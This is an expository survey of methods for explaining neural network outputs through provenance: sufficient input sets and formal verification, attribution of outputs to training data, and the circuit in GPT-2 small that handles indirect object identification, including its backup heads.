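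Ranges computed this way include every value a neuron can take, but they are often too wide. They allow one neuron to be at its highest while another is at its lowest, even if no single input produces both. A fast verifier can therefore fail to confirm that a sufficient set is sufficient. Exact verifiers exist for networks built from max(0, ·) units, but they take much longer.

The usual way to find a subset-minimal set is deletion search. It starts with every feature fixed and goes through them one at a time, using the verifier to check whether the other fixed features would still be sufficient if that feature were freed. If so, the search frees the feature, and otherwise it keeps it fixed. One pass is enough with an exact verifier because, as with database facts, a feature that cannot be freed early in the search cannot be freed later.

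The result depends on the order in which the search tries to free the inputs. In the example with the range 0.5 to 1, a search that begins with x1 frees it and then has to keep x2 and x3. A search that begins with x2 and x3 frees both and keeps only x1. Both results are subset-minimal, but one is twice as large as the other. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

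Features that pass when tested separately may not be safe to free together. With the range 0 to 1, x2 and x3 each pass alone, but freeing both can change the answer. To free several features at once, Boumazouza and colleagues compute a bound on each feature's worst effect and free the whole batch if the bounds together stay within the margin, much as we did by hand above. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies verification to circuits inside a network.

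### The cost of finding the smallest set

Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest sufficient set is harder. For multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made of layers of weighted sums, even checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-complete. One counterexample refutes a set and is easy to check, but it may be very hard to find.

Deciding whether some set of at most k features is sufficient is complete for the higher class Σ₂ᵖ. Problems in this class ask whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is the set of features to fix, and the responses are the completions. Deletion search avoids most of this difficulty because it needs only one verifier query per feature, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

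The problem is easy for a single unit such as the one above. One sorts the inputs by their possible loss and frees them, smallest loss first, until the margin is used up. With the range 0.5 to 1, this frees x2 and x3 and leaves {x1}, the smallest set.

The same approach works for neural additive models, which run each feature through its own small network and add the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) finds the smallest set for these models using only linearly many verifier queries. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the full difficulty returns once each network can take a few features together, even if the number per network has a fixed limit.

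When parts of a network share a feature, losses can no longer be counted feature by feature or part by part. For example, two parts might share the feature x2, with the answer being "yes" if their sum is at least 0. When x2 is 0, the parts contribute −2 and 3. When x2 is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The sum is 1 either way, so x2 can be left free without changing the answer. But each part can drop to −2 on its own, and adding these worst cases gives −4, which wrongly suggests that the answer could change.

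The hardness result of Refaeli and colleagues supports the claim that no polynomial number of verifier queries is always enough to find the smallest set, if the standard assumptions of complexity theory hold. They conclude that the search takes exponentially many queries in the worst case, which is slightly stronger than their result supports. They also find two ways around the problem. One is a stricter definition of sufficiency, used for the heart disease figures above, which requires the answer to stay the same even for the impossible combination of −2 and −2. The other is to allow interactions only within small, separate groups of features.

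With small groups, they could compare the smallest sets with those found by deletion search. On a data set of Californian house prices with eight features, the smallest sets contained 15.7% of the features on average, and deletion in a fixed order left 16.9%. On a credit data set with 22 features, the figures were 21.1% and 55.2%. Deletion took an average of 50 minutes per input on the credit data, and many such runs in related experiments hit the time limit, so unfinished searches probably explain part of the larger gap.

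### Sizes and running times

Images are harder because every pixel is a feature. Bassan and colleagues speed up deletion search by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network produces ranges that always contain the original network's outputs, so any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. When the smaller network is too coarse to show whether a set is sufficient, they split some of the merged neurons and try again.

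| Images | Weights in the network | Largest change to a free pixel | Average explanation at the time limit | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | About 400,000 | 0.01 | 204 of 784 pixels after 100 seconds | 122 seconds |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | About 4.2 million | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024 pixels after 1,000 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | About 600,000 | 0.01 | 231 of 1,024 pixels after 10,000 seconds | 2.8 hours |

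At the same time limits, ordinary deletion search still had 409, 449 and 502 pixels in its explanations.

Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors and SIS, two older methods that check only a sample of alternatives. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient for digits, 3% for objects and 17% for traffic signs. SIS did worse on all three. The test is a little unfair to methods that aim only for a high probability of keeping the answer, but it shows that passing a sampled check is weak evidence of sufficiency.

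Boumazouza and colleagues report shorter times on smaller networks, including a digit classifier with 20 neurons between input and output. For a small traffic-sign network, their method took 7 seconds and fixed 322 features on average. VeriX+, an earlier method with an exact verifier, took 185 seconds and fixed 338. Only VeriX+ guaranteed that its sets were minimal, even though they were larger. This is possible because a subset-minimal set can be much larger than the smallest one.

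They also tried a deeper CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers, on which exact methods ran out of time or memory. Their own method took about 32 minutes per image in its main stage and freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average. They report an average of 241 for the full procedure, which is hard to reconcile with 476 because the later steps can only free more pixels. The explanations are minimal only relative to the verifier, so a pixel may stay in one because the bounds were too loose, even though the answer does not depend on it. The same caution applies to the sigmoid networks in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, whose outputs the verifier encloses in approximate ranges.

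All of these networks are far smaller than a language model with billions of weights.

### Inputs that could never occur

A sufficient set must fix the classifier's answer for every combination of values the free features can take, and many of those combinations make no sense. If a third of the pixels in a photograph stay fixed and the rest take arbitrary values, most of the resulting images look like noise. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) object in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* that people may not care how a classifier treats improbable or impossible inputs. They add that an explanation often has to include many features to guarantee the answer with certainty.

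Ignoring which inputs are possible can also lengthen the list of explanations. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) gives an example in which "is a woman" and "is pregnant" each guarantee the same decision. If everyone recorded as pregnant is also recorded as a woman, the second explanation is redundant because the first already covers those people.

One reply is to restrict the alternatives. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) includes a lower and an upper bound for each feature in the definition, and its image experiments use a small radius around the actual input. Every completion then looks like the original, but the guarantee covers few other inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the radius of 0.001 for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so no other such file falls within the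 range.

If the rules about which inputs are possible are known, a method can apply them directly. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that this leads to smaller abductive explanations, but that the rules are unknown in most cases. Applying the rules can also produce a logically correct explanation that names a feature the classifier ignores. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* describes a classifier that uses only its first feature. Under the rules, a value of the second feature is also a sufficient explanation, because every possible input with that value gets the same class. The database counterpart would be a row that the query did not use but that always appears alongside one it did.

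Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, consider a classifier paired with a second model that detects unusual inputs, so that explanations need to hold only for inputs the detector accepts. Nobody has to write rules for which inputs are normal, but the explanation then depends on both models, and a mistake by the detector can add or remove completions. They also prove that the difficulty of computing explanations can depend considerably on how expressive the description of normal inputs is.

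### Sufficient with high probability

Another response is to drop the requirement of certainty. A set of inputs is δ-sufficient if fixing them and drawing the rest at random keeps the class with probability at least δ. In the three-input unit, suppose x2 and x3 are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Fixing x1 alone keeps the answer unless both are 0, so {x1} is 0.75-sufficient.

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) shows that, even for a single weighted sum with a threshold, a 0.999999-sufficient set can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest fully sufficient one. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs that can each be 0 or 1, and all are currently 1. The first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and the threshold is 1,250. To guarantee the output, we must fix the first input and 250 others. If we fix only the first and set the other 999 at random, about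 half of them will be 1, and the chance that fewer than 250 will be is negligible.

The short explanation is much easier to read, but it no longer includes at least one input from every cause. Setting 750 of the small inputs to 0 would change the answer, and the explanation contains none of them.

Random completions can still be unrealistic if every value is equally likely, so Wang and colleagues draw them from a model of the data, given the features already fixed. This needs an accurate model, and the exact probability that the answer stays the same is hard to compute even for very simple models. They instead use the classifier's average output over the completions, which is easier to compute for some combinations of classifier and data model, and prove that it gives a lower bound on the probability. For example, if the classifier says "yes" when its output is above 0.5, and that output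 can never exceed 1 and averages 0.9, then the answer stays "yes" with a probability of more than (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 80%.

Probabilistic sufficiency also loses monotonicity, because fixing more inputs can make the answer less likely. Suppose a classifier takes two dice as input and outputs "yes" if both show a six or neither does, and the actual throw is two sixes. With nothing fixed, the chance of a "yes" is 26/36, or 72%. With one six fixed, it falls to 1/6, because the other die must match. With both fixed, it is 1. If we require a probability of 70%, deletion search starts with both dice fixed and stops there, because freeing either one lowers the probability to 1/6, even though the empty set meets the requirement.

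Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, for explanations of a single prediction, deletion search can stop at a set that is not subset-minimal. For neural networks, no polynomial-time method can find a subset-minimal set in general unless P = NP, even when the completions come from a fixed, finite data set. Such a method also cannot guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest size, even if that data set has only one point.

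Bassan, Huang and Katz instead average over inputs. They define a global explanation as a set of features that, when fixed at their actual values, preserves the prediction with a high enough average probability across the data. This average is monotone, so deletion search works, and on a finite data set it runs in polynomial time for any model that computes its outputs in polynomial time. But a feature that decides one unusual case may hardly affect the average, so a global explanation cannot replace a witness for a single output.

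## Tracing an output to training examples

Explaining an answer by a set of inputs treats the trained network as fixed. If a language model gives a wrong date, the error may come from documents it was trained on, and someone may want to find them. Tracing the answer to those documents is the most literal counterpart of database provenance, with the training set as the database and the training run followed by a forward pass as the query.

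Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use a notation that fits this comparison well, although the comparison itself is not theirs. Each training example has a data weight, which is 1 if the example is in the training set and 0 if it is not. A learning algorithm A turns a list w of data weights into a trained model. A measurement φ turns the model into a number, usually its loss on one test question. (For a language model, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the correct text, so lower is better.) The whole process is then one function:

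f(w) = φ(A(w))

### Deleting examples and training again

The deletion test for a set S of examples is to train again without S and compare the results:

effect of deleting S = f(training set without S) − f(full training set)

S is a cause in the sense of Bogaerts and colleagues if deleting S changes the answer but deleting any smaller part of S does not.

Witnesses are less useful here because a model trained only on two documents about a bridge could not write English. Every witness would therefore include much text unrelated to the fact in question. The deletion test avoids this problem because it leaves the rest of the training set in place.

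Its drawback is the cost, since even testing every example on its own takes one training run per example.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of a deletion without retraining. It starts from how f responds to a tiny change in one data weight and assumes that the response continues in a straight line until the weight reaches 0. The predicted effect of deleting S is therefore

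−Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the examples i in S.

The derivative has a simple form if training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the score of a training example z for a test question z′ as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss on z changes with each of the network's parameters (its own weights, not the data weights). H is the Hessian, which describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. The product H⁻¹∇L(z), divided by the number of examples n, estimates how far the parameters would shift without z. Multiplying by ∇L(z′) turns that shift into a change in the loss on z′. A positive score means the model would do worse on z′ without z.

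A model with one parameter θ shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose training minimises the average of ½(θ − x)² over the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The best θ is their mean, 5. The gradient for the example 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and H is 1, so the predicted shift from deleting it is −4/3, or about −1.3. The true shift is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3. With n examples the predicted shift is (n − 1)/n of the true shift, so with 1,000 examples it would be 0.1% too small.

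Neural networks violate the assumptions behind the formula. As Sindlinger and colleagues explain, their loss often has flat directions or directions that curve downwards, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. The usual remedy is to replace H with an approximation that can always be inverted, but this changes what the formula estimates. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues say that for a neural network it estimates the "proximal Bregman response function", roughly the effect of giving an example more weight while holding the model close to its present outputs and parameters. They therefore read a score as the trained model's sensitivity to a sentence, not as a forecast of retraining. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the general lesson that one should state the desired quantity before deciding how to approximate it.

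### One model or the average model

A database query returns the same rows regardless of the order in which the table stores them. Neural network training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. *f-INE* (2025) shows that the scores of several common attribution methods also vary with the random seed and the order of the data.

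Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into the distance between the prediction and the average result over many runs, which a better method can reduce, and the variance between runs, which no method can predict from the data. One can make the question definite again by fixing the seed and the order of the data, so that f depends only on the data weights, or by trying to predict what happens over many runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) take the second approach in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* and look for examples that change the distribution of outputs, even if the average stays the same. They also show that influence functions arise in this setting without assuming convexity.

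Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran the deletion test in its most literal form. They took 1,024 passages from Wikipedia and picked 50 of them before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained the small language model GPT-2 once on all the passages and once without each of the 50, which makes 2,550 runs. They averaged the effects over the seeds and compared them with the predicted effects on 487 test passages. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.36 for an existing method and 0.40 for their own. The predictions are clearly better than chance, but they are a poor guide to what a particular deletion would do. (Most passages picked at random probably have small effects, which makes the test a hard one.)

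Fixing the seed gives far better results. The method of Ilyas and Engstrom goes backwards through every step of the training run and computes the derivative of f exactly, which takes three to five times as much compute as training for each test question. They tested it by repeatedly fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, with a random 1% of the data left out. The predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test on a smaller language model with 2,048 training passages and 300 retrained models. They also tried a version that uses less compute by handling several test questions in each backward pass.

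| Test | Deleted | How the prediction was made | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-2, average of 50 seeds | One passage | Approximate formula | 0.36 to 0.40 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom, Gemma-2B, fixed seed | Random 1% | Exact derivative | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues, 92 million parameters, fixed seed | Random 1% or 5% | Exact derivative | 0.995 or 0.996 |
| The same model | Random 1% or 5% | 50 backward passes for 500 questions | 0.39 |
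| The same model | Random 1% or 5% | 100 backward passes for 500 questions | 0.55 |

The exact derivative is still only a straight-line approximation. For an image classifier, Chen and colleagues found that its correlation fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data deleted to 0.78 with 5% deleted. The approximation also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures are not smooth and need adjusting first. Both groups start from an already pretrained language model and trace only the fine-tuning data, so a fact that the model learned in pretraining has no source in that "database".

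### Two documents that teach the same fact

Suppose two documents, A and B, both state the year a bridge opened, and the model gives the right year if it trained on at least one of them. Deleting one document at a time gives both a score of zero, just as canceling one flight at a time identifies none of the flights in the flights example. The only cause is the set {A, B}. Testing A after deleting B, as a contingency, would show that A matters.

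An influence function also underestimates the effect of deleting redundant documents, even if its derivative is exact. Suppose the probability of the right year is 1 − e^(−3s), where s is the sum of the data weights of A and B. The probability is 99.8% with both documents, 95% with one and 0% with neither. The curve is almost flat where both are present, so the predicted loss from deleting both is only 1.5 percentage points, while the actual loss is 99.8 points.

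The high correlations in the table do not rule this out, because a method can predict the effects of random deletions almost perfectly and still miss A and B, the only two sources of a fact. If each test deletes a random 1% of the data, it removes both about once in 10,000 tries, so all 300 retrained models will almost certainly have been trained on at least one of them. Deleting 5% removes both about once in 400 tries.

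Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how repetition affects attribution scores in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a language model with four billion parameters on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and varied the number of documents teaching each fact from 1 to 50. For a fact taught by N documents, they measured what share of those documents ranked among the N highest-scoring. With the method TRAK, the share fell from about 90% with one document per fact to less than 10% with 50. With EK-FAC, another approximation of the influence formula, it fell from 70% to 45%.

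This is partly due to the benchmark, which counts every document that teaches the fact as correct. That standard is closer to lineage than to the deletion test. If 50 documents teach a fact, a score near zero for each may be a good estimate of the effect of deleting that document alone.

But Yu and colleagues also found a flaw in the scores. Standard training loss multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model is 99% sure of the value that a function returns, the token stating that value counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would. In a test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents mixed in, removing this factor and using only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of relevant documents that a simple gradient method found from 1% to 100%. Removing the factor also improved results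 by up to 4.9 times on a separate benchmark that involves retraining.

Deleting several high-scoring examples together is a better test when there are duplicates. *DATE-LM* (2025) plants false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada, then deletes the ten highest-scoring examples for each altered name and retrains. False answers were less frequent after these deletions than after deletions chosen by simpler baselines. The test still depends on the ranking, because a single remaining copy could be enough to teach the false fact.

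### Facts that survive deletion

Sindlinger and colleagues chose which examples to delete based on their content, without using scores. They trained a GPT-2 model on Wikipedia and looked at 3,221 facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, whose two names occur together at least ten times. For the facts the model had learned, they removed every sentence containing both names, as well as sentences with only one of the names if that name was fairly rare. Then they trained a second model on what was left.

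Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The first model got about 660 of the facts right. The second got 261 of those wrong, but still got about 400 right without the sentences they seemed to come from. The filter may have missed some sentences that use other names for the same thing, but a model can also predict a fact from related ones.

Judging by the figures, roughly 160 answers also went from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to competition between answers. For example, the full model got the capital of the Czech Republic wrong, but without "Warsaw" in the data, "Prague" could become the top answer. Adding data can thus remove a correct answer, which never happens with a monotone query. Some changes in both directions may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once and presented the data to the two models in different orders.

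In the grammar tests, removing sentences with words like "himself" raised accuracy on such words by 3.6 points for a model trained on 68 million tokens but lowered it by 2.7 points for one trained on 130 million. Each result comes from a single run, so this reversal could also be noise.

Influence scores were a weak guide to the deleted sentences for the facts that did depend on them. At most 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained both names, or 35% for a model trained on different texts. The scores did better for some grammatical patterns, with up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". In the Wikipedia model, most of the high-scoring sentences for a fact contained just one of its two names. These may well have had some influence, since a model trained on text that often mentions "Paris" is more likely to answer "Paris".

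Small contributions of this kind add up. Li and colleagues took ten test passages, deleted the highest-scoring passages for them from a training set of 232,585 passages, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Deleting the top 128 raised perplexity by 0.9, the top 1% by 2.9, the top 10% by 7.9 and the top 25% by 13.1. Part of the increase comes from training for fewer steps, but deleting the lowest-scoring 25% lowered perplexity by 4.2 despite the shorter training.

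Most rows in a database contribute nothing to a given query result, but almost every training example shifts a network's parameters at least slightly, and every output depends on those parameters. The lineage of an output, in Cui and Widom's sense, is therefore close to the whole training set, and a list short enough to read can only approximate it.

### Training text that matches word for word

A much faster way to link an output to training data is to search for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word anywhere in 4.6 trillion tokens of training text. It stores the starting positions of all passages in alphabetical order, so it can look up a phrase as in a dictionary. It keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance,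 fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well their wording fits the question and answer. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

When OLMo generated the statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the system displayed web pages containing the same phrase. A reader can open these pages and judge whether they are reliable.

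Matching an output to training documents resembles where-provenance, which identifies the cell from which a database query copied a value. But a matching document shows only that the same words were in the training data. The model may have learned the fact from a paraphrase, and deleting the matching document might not change the output. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it.

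Word-for-word search also misses sources that were copied with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The search did well on seven-token snippets, but beyond 15 tokens it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a method that compares overlapping fragments, because each renamed variable interrupts the match.

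Searching for training examples with similar meaning instead of identical words still does not identify which ones influenced an output. Li and colleagues compared two methods on a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo. One retrieved training examples that the model represents similarly to the test question, and the other used gradients to select them. Another language model rated the first method's examples as more relevant, at 2.8 against 2.5 out of 5. But one extra training step on the gradient method's examples raised the probability of the test answer nearly four times as much as a step on the first method's examples.

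### Networks that name their own examples

In *Provenance Networks*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis train the model itself to point to training examples. Their main design has two branches that share some layers. One branch predicts the class of an image, and the other has an output for each training image and is trained to identify which one it has been given. Given a new image, the second branch identifies the training image that it scores as most similar.

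On handwritten digits, the network classified 99.1% of images correctly and recognised 98.2% of its training images. The second figure measures how well the network identifies images it has already seen, not whether the named image influenced the classification of a new one. When Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis trained on 30% of the digits, the first branch classified 98.9% of test images correctly, but the first example named by the second branch implied the right class for only 79.7%.

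The design identifies a training example for every prediction and needs little extra computation once training is complete, but it doesn't guarantee that the example would pass the deletion test. The method is also hard to scale, because the second branch grows with the number of training examples it can identify.

### From training examples back to the raw data

Training examples have a history of their own. Before training, someone usually removes columns, fills in missing values and converts categories to numbers. Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025), in *From XAI to XEE*, join this history to influence scores. They first find the most influential training examples for a prediction, then look up the recorded provenance of each. In symbols, the explanation of a prediction h(x) is

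{prov(d) : d is one of the influential examples for h(x)}.

One example is a small network that predicts which Titanic passengers survived. For its prediction about Lucile Carter, an influence method identified three other passengers as influential training examples, including Lillian Asplund. Asplund's age was missing from the original table, and the provenance record shows that a script filled the gap with the median age. A user can therefore find out that an influential example contains a filled-in value rather than a recorded one.

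The provenance record is the stronger half of this explanation because it describes operations that actually took place. The list of influential passengers is an estimate, and Missier and colleagues leave its validation out of their example. The record is still incomplete by the standard of lineage, because Asplund's missing age was filled in with the median of all the known ages, and her history does not include them. Deleting another passenger from the raw table could change her filled-in age, so a full deletion test would have to repeat the data preparation as well as the training.

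In *From why-provenance to why+provenance*, Missier and Torlone (2024) point out that database theory's why-provenance and how-provenance rely on an exact definition of what each operation in a query means, and that many data preparation tools have no such definition. One of their cases is ActiveClean, which alternates between training a model and correcting the data. The model from each round helps decide which examples a person should correct next, so the training set is partly a product of training, and deleting one example can change which others get corrected.

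## A circuit in GPT-2 small and its backup heads

Tokens and training examples exist outside the network. The remaining candidates for the role of tuples are the network's own components. The most studied circuit in a language model belongs to GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model continues unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification.

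A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, then turns the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtract the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The model's score on the task is the average of this difference over many sentences built from 15 templates. The full model scores 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John".

### Twenty-six heads

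Three steps would be enough to solve the task: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out roughly these steps. An attention head gives a weight to each token up to the current one and adds information from the heavily weighted tokens to the numbers at the current position. A head "attends" to the tokens that get most of its weight.

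| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by a different method, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition (S for "subject") | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and lower the attention that later heads give to "John" |
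| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly do the name movers' work when the name movers are missing |

They found the heads by working backwards from the output. For one head at a time, they replaced the signal it sends directly to the output with the signal it sends for a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the score changed. After identifying the name movers, they did the same for the signals that reach those heads, and so on back to the early layers. Cui and Widom trace lineage in much the same way, step by step from the result. But in the circuit someone has to decide how large an effect must be to count, a choice that doesn't arise for database rows because each row either contributes or doesn't.

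To test a circuit, Wang and colleagues knock out every head outside it, replacing each head's activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The average still indicates that a name comes next, but not which name. They leave the blocks of neurons between the attention layers in place. Knocking out all but the first of these blocks lowers the score to −1.1, and the model then rates the wrong name as more likely. The circuit therefore explains the task only if these blocks keep running.

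### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model, C a circuit, and F(C) the score with everything outside C knocked out. Faithfulness requires a small value of

|F(M) − F(C)|.

The 26-head circuit's score differs from the model's by 0.46, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's score. In database terms, a faithful circuit is a witness, because the result survives when everything else is removed. Being faithful does not make it sufficient in the stronger sense, because the test tries only one replacement value for each head outside the circuit, rather than a range.

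A circuit with 13 of these heads, and no backup or negative name movers, comes closer to the full model, with a difference of 0.1. If faithfulness were the only requirement, half of the circuit would be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues keep the other heads because they want to capture everything the model uses. They imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and combines their outputs with "or". Either circuit alone is faithful, but an explanation should include both.

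They therefore add a criterion of completeness. For every set K of heads in C, it requires a small value of

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|,

where C \ K means C without the heads in K. The circuit and the model have to respond alike to the same removals. In the example with two circuits, let C be the first circuit and K all of it. Nothing is left of C, but the model still has the second circuit and does the task as well as before, so C is incomplete.

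For a monotone query with a yes-or-no result, a set C meets this criterion if and only if it includes every minimal witness, though Wang and colleagues do not compare the criterion with database theory. If C includes them all, any minimal witness that survives a deletion in the full database also survives in C. If C lacks part of some minimal witness W, deleting everything in C that lies outside W leaves W intact in the full database, which still yields the result, but leaves C with only part of W, which is not enough.

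Knockout completeness is therefore the same requirement as preserving all causes, one of the postulates of Bogaerts and colleagues. It is weaker than derivation completeness. In the earlier example of the manager and the deputy, an explanation that cites only the manager's signature passes the knockout test, although it omits the derivation that uses both signatures.

Checking every K is impractical, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and sets they built one head at a time to maximize the gap. The gaps were small for random subsets and whole classes, but the search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score. One such set contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The smaller circuit of 13 heads did clearly worse on random subsets and whole classes,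 but about equally badly on the sets found by search. The 26-head circuit is therefore incomplete by Wang and colleagues' own criterion, and they report that it fails their hardest tests.

The remaining criterion, minimality, is meant to exclude irrelevant heads. For every head v in C, there must be some set K of other heads in C that gives a large value of

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|.

K corresponds to a contingency in the sense of Meliou and colleagues, since a head may look useless until certain others are removed. For every head in the circuit, there was some K for which also removing the head changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's score, which is a low threshold. For two of the backup heads, K contains all the name movers and negative heads. Removing K brings the score down to 0.45, and removing the backup head as well brings it to 0.41. In a database, a contingency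 must leave the answer in place, and the next deletion must remove it. Here, removing K already eliminates most of the score, and the correct name still scores higher on average after the backup head is removed too.

The formula also ignores the direction of the change. With one negative name mover already gone, removing the other raises the score from 3.13 to 4.07, and this counts as evidence that the head belongs in the circuit. Even a name mover can have the wrong sign. Removing the three of them one after another takes the circuit from 2.62 to 2.26, then to 1.91, then back up to 2.11. (The 2.62 for the intact circuit is hard to reconcile with the 87% above, which implies about 3.10, so these figures are best compared only with one another.)

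*An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, a post signed by Niels and Iván from a 2023–24 training programme, examines the three criteria. In one example, node A does a task perfectly, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1 and cancel out. Removing only one of these two ruins the result, so the circuit with all three nodes passes the minimality test, even though A alone is enough. The same circuit fails the test if we treat the cancelling pair as a single node. The post also shows that a circuit of A and the −1 node is incomplete and that removing a node makes it complete, even though the completeness criterion is supposed to detect missing parts.

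Their remedy for minimality is to test every subset of nodes instead of single nodes, which brings back the problem of excessive computation. For small image classifiers, researchers have since defined several grades of minimality and proved which of them a circuit meets. Completeness behaves oddly because K may be empty, which reduces the formula to faithfulness. An unfaithful circuit is therefore always incomplete, whatever the reason for its poor score.

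### Heads that respond to a removal

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they knocked out all three at once. They expected the task to fail, but the score fell by only 5%. Other heads now had large direct effects on the output, and the negative name movers opposed the right name less.

The eight backups are the heads outside the other classes whose direct effect after the knockout exceeded 2%, a threshold that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. Only four closely resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to "John".

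Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that what the backups contribute depends on whether the name movers are working. They measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference, using sentences from one template, on which the intact model scores 2.57. A provenance polynomial, p + b, would treat either group as enough but leave out this dependence. Its terms would be like the routes through Rome and Vienna in f1·f2 + f3·f4, where the route through Vienna is the same whether or not the flight to Rome runs.

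| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The backups' contribution to the right name roughly triples. The other heads' contribution rises by about the same amount, from negative to positive, so the documented backups account for only about half of the compensation.

To test whether this response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. If a database had two independent routes, removing the first and holding the second fixed would make no difference, because the second never changes. In GPT-2 small, holding the backups fixed lowered the score by a further 0.57.

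In a proof about fully dormant backups, Gong and colleagues use a formula that fits this behaviour better than p + b:

output = q + (1 − q)·b.

Here q is 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if they are not, and b is the same for the backup. The output is 1 when q is 1, whatever b is, and equals b when q is 0. As a logical formula, this is "P or (not-P and Q)", the earlier formula for a passenger who takes the train only if the plane is cancelled. The backup appears in no proof of the actual output, but it is part of the only cause.

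This helps with a question that Niels and Iván leave open. They point out that a circuit counts as complete only if it contains all the backup heads, and that one can argue for or against this requirement. An account of how the model produced "Mary" can leave out a dormant backup head, just as an account of the flight can leave out the train, but an account of what it would take to prevent "Mary" has to include that head. The real backup heads are only partly dormant, so there is some case for including them in both accounts.

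Removing the name movers does not change a backup head's weights, but it can change the head's input. Each layer reads the sum of everything that earlier layers have written, so removing a head in layer 9 changes the input to the heads in layers 10 and 11. This cannot explain all eight backups, because two of them are in layer 9. Two of the name movers are also in layer 9 and the third is in layer 10, so none of them affects the input to those two backups. The two backups therefore produce exactly the same output with or without the name movers, and any growth in their effect must arise in later steps.

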